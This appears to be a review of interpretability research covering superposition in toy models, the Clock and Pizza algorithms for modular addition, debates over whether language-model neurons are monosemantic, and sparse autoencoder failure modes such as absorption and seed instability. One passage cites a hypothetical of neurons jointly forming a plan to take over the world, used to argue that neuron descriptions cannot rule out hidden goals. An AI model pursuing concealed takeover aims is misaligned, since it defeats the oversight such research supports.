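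Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the basic experiment and caught an error only because the right answer was known. A network with 20 features and 20 activations can give each feature its own activation, so none need to share. Yet about 82% of the features appeared to share activations when each feature was zero 99% of the time. This happened because rare features gave the network few examples to learn from, and training for 8,000 steps instead of 1,500 removed the effect. The same error could be mistaken for superposition in a language model, where nobody knows the number of features.

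These experiments show that training finds overlapping arrangements. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculated how much a network can gain from them. They replaced ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, which suppresses interference. Cubing reduces an overlap of 0.3 to 0.027 but leaves a reading of 1 unchanged. They measured the gain as the reduction in squared error compared with always outputting zero. If each feature is active with probability *p* and the network has *d* activations, the best gain without overlap is proportional to *pd*. With overlap and cubing, it is proportional to *pd*³, as long as there are more than *d*³ features and *p* is below about 1/*d*³.

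Overlap therefore multiplies the gain by about 100, up to a constant factor, when there are ten activations and each feature is active on fewer than one input in a thousand. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds are far apart and the exact gain is unknown. The proof also does not cover ReLU, so it supports Elhage and colleagues' explanation without proving it for their network.

### Testing whether a method finds planted features

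Bal also used planted features to test sparse autoencoders. The network had 32 features and eight activations, and it learned to store 22 features and drop the ten least important. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 directions each on the network's activations. Researchers usually count a feature as recovered if one of the autoencoder's directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, where 1 means the directions are identical. By this standard, an autoencoder that could use four directions per input recovered all 22 stored features.

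Bal next presented each feature on its own 500 times and recorded whether the matching direction became active. In each of two training runs, two of the 22 directions never became active, although their similarity to the matching features was above 0.999.

Opposite pairs caused this. For example, the network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had learned one direction for both. The usual matching rule ignores the sign, so it matched that direction to both features. But this autoencoder can output only positive strengths, so the direction became active for feature 1 and never for feature 8. Deleting it had no effect on feature 8's output, but setting it to a negative value raised that output by about 310 times the average change in the others. Someone could therefore use this direction to produce feature 8 but not to detect it. A matching rule that took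 the sign into account would have rejected the match with feature 8.

Bal's experiment with a deliberately worse autoencoder does not support the much higher failure rate given in the paper's abstract. The abstract states that up to 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 standard had inactive directions, but the 77% is 17 of all 22 best matches, and Bal mentions only one of the 17 as having passed. In the second run, 18 features passed and three of them had inactive directions.

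These rates vary too much between runs of one tiny network to predict the rate in a language model. In a small trial on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Bal used a looser standard and found one inactive direction among seven matches. The toy network still shows that a nearly perfect geometric match does not guarantee that the direction becomes active when the feature is present, so researchers have to test that separately.

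### An algorithm recovered from the weights

Researchers can use planted features to test whether a method finds what a network represents. They can also train a network on a task with simple rules, such as modular addition, to test explanations of what it computes. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13 rather than 126. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

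Nanda and colleagues then worked out the learned algorithm from the weights. The network first turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The frequency *w* is 2π*k*/113, where *k* is the number of times the points go round the circle as *a* runs from 0 to 113. The network relied on five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its middle layers combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

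$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The last step gives every possible answer *c* a score by adding up the following quantity over the five frequencies:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so all five cosines equal 1. If the frequencies count equally, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 5, and its neighbour 14 scores about −2. One frequency would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 14 alone, the wrong answer 21 would score 0.998, almost the same as 13. Over all five frequencies, 21 scores only 1.4.

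Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the network, since the wave patterns in the weights might have been irrelevant to the output. A formula with a single frequency closely described 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. The algorithm implies that the output depends on ten directions in activation space, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

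Knowing the algorithm also helped Nanda and colleagues explain the sudden jump. They took copies of the network saved earlier in training and removed the five frequencies from their outputs. From about 1,400 passes onwards, this made the answers on training pairs increasingly worse. The network was therefore already replacing memorised answers with the general method about 8,000 passes before its results on unseen pairs improved. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers. However, this explanation came after the fact. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

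The network may also have been unusually easy to interpret. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues estimated how many features networks use per neuron. In toy models with planted features, their estimates correlated at 0.94 with the known degree of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found no more features than neurons, probably because the inputs in such tasks are not sparse. Success in interpreting these networks is therefore weak evidence that the same analysis would work where many features overlap.

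### A different algorithm for the same task

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others placed the numbers on circles the same way but used a different method, the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, and so do 2 and 4. Both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The numbers 8 and 10 add up to 18, which is also 6 on the clock, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 9, opposite 3. All pairs that add up to 6 have midpoints on the line from 3 to 9, and every other sum has its own line. A network can therefore find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

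This fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the score includes this weakness as an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Unlike the Clock score, the Pizza score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues found this dependence in a network whose attention they had held constant. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, and the Clock algorithm needs it to multiply the inputs. When they limited this network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network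 got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because each circle handled pairs of inputs that the others could not.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and attention strength, the learned algorithm switched abruptly between Clock and Pizza, and some networks learned neither. A researcher who knew the earlier result and found circles in the Pizza network could easily have assumed that it used the Clock. An incorrect formula still explained three quarters of the Pizza network's outputs.

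The finding counts against a strict form of the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Sawant and Krejčí write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) that without universality, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed". That is too pessimistic for this task, because Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements that usually distinguish the algorithms automatically. A common description might also exist at a higher level, such as the one proposed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Researchers still have to check each new network instead of assuming that an explanation carries over.

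### Overlap as a cause of smooth scaling

Toy networks may also help explain why the loss of language models falls so smoothly as the models grow. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' network in which some features were much more common than others, and used weight decay to control how much the features overlapped. With enough weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and its loss came from those it left out. The loss then followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did.

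Reversing the weight decay, so that it pushed every direction towards length 1, made the network store all the features in overlapping directions, and the loss then came from interference. Squared overlaps in *m* dimensions are typically about 1/*m*, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss. This held for many frequency patterns, except when a few features were far more common than the rest.

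Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open-weight language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The squared overlaps between the tokens' directions in the last layer fell roughly as 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*^0.91, so doubling the width reduced it by about 47%.

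The match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a model in which loss falls as 1/*m* because many parameters perform the same noisy computation and their errors average out, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. Their measurements of overlap also cover only the last layer. Earlier layers add their own losses, and Liu and colleagues could only argue that these probably fall at a similar rate.

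If their explanation is right, storing many features in overlapping directions lowers a network's loss but makes the features harder for researchers to separate. Liu and colleagues suggest encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones, but this could make the smaller models harder to interpret. Widening a network reduces the overlap if the set of features stays fixed. On this account, larger networks would be harder to interpret if they also represented many more features.

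### Language models built to be readable

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models that OpenAI researchers trained with most of the weights forced to zero. This made the models less efficient, but left few connections to trace, with the aim of making them easier to understand. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers searched the sparse models and ordinary dense models of similar loss for the smallest circuit that could do the task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller on average. Deleting a circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so the rest contained no equally good substitute.

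In a dense model, one weight can do different things in many different circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a much larger fraction than in dense models.

However, a sparse model needs far more computation than a dense one to reach the same ability. Ordinary chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. If only one weight in 100 is nonzero, a model needs about 100 times as much computation per token as a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights. Sparse training is unlikely to be used to build frontier models unless the computation required falls sharply.

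The OpenAI researchers also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", linear maps that translate activations between the two models at each layer. They trained the combination to predict text well even when some layers came from one model and some from the other. A researcher could then study a computation in the sparse model and use the bridges to test the explanation on the dense one. The test matters because the two models, like the Clock and Pizza networks, could reach the same answers by different methods.

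## Reading single neurons

A network trained on photographs or web text learns its own features, so researchers have to work out what its neurons respond to. They usually run the network on a large collection of inputs and save those that activate a neuron most. A person or a language model then looks for what the saved inputs have in common and writes a short description, such as "boats". Finally, researchers test the description on new inputs. A neuron for boats should activate for a photograph of a canoe but not for one of an empty pier.

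Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can mislead. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 passages out of 100,000, and the 20 strongest all concern shipwrecks. A researcher who reads only those 20 could conclude that the neuron responds to shipwrecks, even if half of the other 980 passages are recipes. Explanations of neurons also change with the dataset, according to a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that Shone and Dunlap (2026) cite in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

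The method also does not account for what a neuron does once it is active. Shone and Dunlap give an example from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model from Meta. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron does not mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to respond to a mixture of unrelated topics, even though it promotes the same name in both cases.

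### Curves, cats and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons and took their examples from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. They most thoroughly tested the curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle. When they adjusted an artificial image to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, curves appeared in the image. The photographs that activated the neuron most contained curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves at that angle also activated it, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle began to respond.

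Olah and colleagues also checked the weights and found that the strong positive weights into a curve detector traced out a curve. Later neurons used the detector's output to detect circles and spirals. When they set all the weights of a replacement detector by hand, following their explanation, it behaved much like the original. They still could not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally or weakly activates these neurons.

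Another neuron in InceptionV1, numbered 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it was detecting some subtle feature shared by cats and cars. They called the neuron polysemantic and suspected that superposition was the cause.

Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher cannot examine separately.

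### Automated descriptions

Language models have too many neurons to study by hand. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe them. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a description. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score depended on how closely the predictions followed the real activations.

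Cammarata, who had started the project, reports in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. A low score did not prove that a neuron had no simple meaning, because GPT-4 could have missed the meaning or made poor predictions from a correct description. But people did no better on a small one-layer model that Anthropic studied in the same year as the project. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron there scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

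Neurons also differ by layer. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues searched language models for the smallest sets of neurons from which they could read a given feature. Early layers tended to represent features with combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to one property of the context, such as its language. A percentage for a whole network therefore averages over layers that may be very different.

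### The cat and car neuron reinterpreted

Cammarata later joined Goodfire, an interpretability company, and went back to InceptionV1. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening the familiar grid of cat and car images and asking, for the first time, what single thing they might all show. He saw almost at once that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

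The neuron's response to other objects supports this reading. It also activates for fox faces and V-shaped flames, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and round shapes lower its activation. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the nose of a bullet train and the corner of a pool table, which the label "cats and cars" would not have predicted.

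The V shape may not be the whole explanation, because it does not obviously account for the furry legs that Olah and colleagues found. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature, which is a weaker claim than that it detects Vs wherever they occur.

Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity has a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first learns one pattern and then learns others that develop from it. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

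In other cases, he says, the researcher has missed the connection between the inputs that activate a neuron. One neuron in a frontier language model responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. The strings were in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded them, he found words containing "pr". The Bengali text also fitted the pattern once he translated it.

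He attributes much of the remaining disorder in InceptionV1 to its design. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If other researchers confirm this, a lack of neurons cannot have been the main cause of the disorder, because the improved network had no more neurons than the original.

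### What the percentages count

Cammarata also returned to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. With a sample of that size, chance could shift the figure by about four percentage points either way.

His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, counted poles instead of neurons. Each neuron in such a model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A pole is one of these two signs. If a neuron responds to ships with positive activations and to tax law with negative ones, each of its two poles responds to only one subject.

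Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. The share of whole neurons with a single job must be lower unless the two poles of a neuron usually do related things. Even if they did, both poles would have one main job in only 81% of neurons, assuming that whether one pole has one main job is independent of whether the other does.

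| Network | Share | Unit counted | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | Neurons | GPT-4's description predicts the activations well enough |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | about 70% | Neurons, in a sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | about 90% | Poles | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| InceptionV1, improved design | 99–100% | Neurons in the last layer | Easy to interpret |

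thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. The two results for GPT-2 XL come closer, since the network is the same, but both the tools and the standard changed between them. Scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method would show how much of the increase came from better descriptions.

Cammarata acknowledges that his figures depend on choices, such as how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If he considers only strong activations, the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though he bases this on small samples. He included an overall number because early readers felt lost without one, but he warns against treating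 it as precise.

### Objections and replies

One OpenAI employee thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history". According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

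The "iy" neuron illustrates how a long enough chain of meanings can connect almost anything if each new meaning only has to resemble the one before it. Very broad descriptions have the same weakness. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and explains that they are all manufactured in Italy. Since many other things are too, the description would be informative only if the neuron also responded to Italian ceramics and ignored Japanese sports cars.

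Cammarata replies that the number of meanings a person counts matters little. He proposes viewing a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. He thinks the important question is why they share a neuron. This answers part of the objection, since a researcher can often interpret a weight that carries related meanings without separating them. But someone monitoring a model for one of those meanings would still get false alarms from the others.

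Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata had himself called it a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper. That paper appeared on 10 November. For it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents run experiments on the neurons of another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in several ways:

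- A second model used a description to judge whether the neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. Deleting the neuron damages the network's predictions, and putting the predicted activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair.
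- A model wrote text from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

This is much better evidence than the essay's percentages, because wrong descriptions would have failed. The first test is the easiest, though. Random text rarely comes close to a neuron's subject, so the description "ships" would pass even if the neuron responded only to sinking ships. The third test shows that the described content activates the neuron, but not whether other content does too. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. They describe one that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The shared ending of "Colorado" and "tornado" may be relevant.

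Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the weak activations matter. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks (the experts). For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. They call the effects modest. But by the corrected formula for Chinchilla, training that model on ten times as much text would lower its loss by only a little over 2%, so a change of this size may matter for some abilities.

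The result also looks less clear-cut in other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert in their model that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the model needed about 12% of its active neurons.

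Even perfect descriptions of 286,000 neurons would not explain how those neurons work together to produce a token. Nanda argues, according to HeadTopics, that researchers must explain how neurons connect into circuits. Hindustan Times reports that he worries a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might together be part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately absurd, but a list of descriptions would not rule it out. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, according to Media Monitor. His figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a researcher can know what most neurons respond to without being able to explain most of the computation.

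In his essay, Cammarata proposes that researchers study circuits by watching data flow between neurons and using large numbers of AI agents to test their explanations. He expects the work to get easier over time, as with a crossword, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

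### Telling the explanations apart

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways this can happen. Features may have perpendicular directions that do not line up with individual neurons, as with "curve" and "fur" in the earlier two-neuron example. The network may also represent something non-linearly. For example, a neuron that holds one coordinate of the circle for the days of the week would respond to several days.

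The neuron may also track a quantity that the observer has not thought of. A comment on the same post gives the hypothetical example of a neuron whose activation rises both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix. The neuron would look polysemantic to anyone who had never heard of entropy, which rises in both cases. *Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, mentions that unrelated features can also end up on one neuron even when the network has room to keep them apart.

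Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that a neuron's contribution can usually be interpreted in context. However, a neuron could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions, so the finding does not settle why a neuron has the meanings it has.

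Changing the size of the network is a more direct test. If networks use superposition because they run out of neurons, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things than one in a larger network. If recursive generalization is responsible, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to a broader but still coherent category. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports the second pattern. In small networks one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds.

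A person or a language model has to judge whether a category is coherent, and either may be too quick to find a common theme. As a control, a researcher could mix the inputs that most strongly activate two unrelated neurons, present them as one neuron's inputs, and measure how often the judge still finds a single meaning. If that happened nearly as often as with real neurons, a judgement of "one meaning" would be weak evidence that a neuron has only one. The experiment also needs repeating on language models, which have to store far more concepts than a network that classifies photographs.

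Another test is to examine copies of a network saved during training. If recursive generalization is right, a neuron's meanings should branch out one after another, each close to an earlier one. Under superposition, an unrelated meaning could appear without any intermediate ones. Cammarata says the branching pattern has held everywhere he has watched neurons develop, including in the hardest-to-read neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1.

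The connections to later layers also matter, because a network gains little from packing a feature into other neurons unless later neurons can use it. *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature. Cammarata now says that none does, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind. A linear readout might still recover the car feature from the dog neurons, so testing whether the network itself uses it requires following the network's own weights.

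## Reading features with sparse autoencoders

If a network stores its features as overlapping directions, a list of neuron descriptions will miss many of them. Researchers then have to find the directions, and the best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders have found millions of directions, many of which people can describe, but it is still unclear how many are features that the network uses.

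### Encoding and rebuilding an activation

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a much longer list of strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds *x* as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a version equivalent to this one:

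$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

The encoder uses the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b*ᵢ to calculate the strength *f*ᵢ, and the decoder multiplies that strength by the direction *v*ᵢ. The list *c* is a constant starting point. Many researchers call each entry in the long list a latent, because "feature" would imply that the network itself uses it.

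If every direction has length 1, training reduces the quantity

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by *λ*. The penalty adds up the latents' strengths instead of counting the active ones, because a count changes in jumps and has no slope for training to follow.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, and an autoencoder has three latents with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation (3, 4.1), the encoder might calculate:

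- latent 1: 3 − 4.1 = −1.1, which ReLU sets to 0
- latent 2: −2 × 3 + 4.1 = −1.9, which ReLU sets to 0
- latent 3: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.1 − 0.08 = 5.

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.01. If *λ* is 0.2, the penalty is 1 and the total is 1.01. Strengths of (3, 4.1, 0) would rebuild the activation exactly, but the penalty would bring the total to 1.42. Training therefore favours using one latent with a small error, whether the network stored one concept here or two.

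The penalty also pulls every strength towards zero, which makes the rebuilt activations too weak. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths for each input. Many later autoencoders use this method, called TopK.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published results for autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, trained on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

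Some latents had clear subjects. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Another responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to misspellings in ordinary prose. The latents were not simply copies of neurons. In a random sample, 82% of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Randomly selected latents were also easier to interpret than randomly selected neurons, though researchers have since found better ways to describe neurons.

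The latents did not cover every concept the model could use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. They estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million working latents, because the other 65% had stopped responding to anything.

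They also expected the necessary training text to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Going from 12 million latents to a billion, about 83 times as many, would then take about 83 times as much text and nearly 7,000 times (83 × 83) the compute. However, a missing latent does not prove that the information is missing. For example, latents for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, even if it has no latent of its own.

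A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Only 7% of the latents had stopped responding. To measure what the autoencoder missed, they replaced one layer's activations with the reconstructions and ran the rest of the model on them. GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage it does with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The two results are compatible because small reductions in loss take a lot of compute. Cutting training compute to a tenth would raise the loss by only about 0.08, according to the corrected formula for Chinchilla.

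### The unexplained remainder

A larger autoencoder usually leaves a smaller error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the remaining error consists of rare features the autoencoder has yet to learn, using published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation predicted about half of the error itself, and a similar map predicted more than 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

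The part of the error that the linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the autoencoders grew. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on this part alone, its reconstructions were worse and its latents harder to interpret than those of an autoencoder trained on the predictable part. A slower, more thorough search for the best latent strengths reduced the unpredictable part only slightly, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause.

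This remainder matters to the network's predictions, because each part of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. If the trend continues, larger autoencoders will never account for everything in these layers. Gao and colleagues also found that their GPT-4 results fitted best when they assumed that some error would remain however large the autoencoder became. They suggested that activations may contain noise or other structure that a short sum of directions cannot capture.

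### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents also affects how finely an autoencoder divides a subject. Of three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting. It need not be a problem, since coarse and fine divisions can both be reasonable, but it means that researchers can't count the network's features by counting latents.

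Absorption is more misleading. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. Yet it did not activate on the word "short", because another latent, which responded to variants of "short", had absorbed the information about the first letter.

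The penalty on active latents explains this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, and the word "short" activates both with strength 1. Two separate latents would have a total strength of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation with a strength of 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers its penalty by using the combined latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent inactive.

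Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four planted features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature, active on 5% of inputs, occur only with another, active on 25%. The latent for the more common feature did not activate when the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its feature.

Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing an autoencoder's size or its number of active latents altered the rate of absorption but did not eliminate it. Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly would not reveal absorption, because all those texts would fit the latent's description. A researcher has to collect words that should activate the latent and check whether any fail to. This is easy when the latent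 represents a word's first letter, but much harder when it represents deception, because nobody has a complete list of cases.

### Different seeds, different latents

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a "seed". If autoencoders found the network's own features, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seed. They matched the latents of each pair and counted a match as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared.

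Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, so a researcher who trained only that autoencoder might never have found the citation latent. With nine seeds on a smaller model, Pythia 160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still appeared in none of the others.

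Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The 75% figure is higher partly because their autoencoders had only 16,384 latents, and overlap tends to fall as autoencoders grow. They also compared only the decoder directions.

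Removing unstable latents did less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for how rarely they were active. Word fragments came up in 39% of the automated descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable ones.

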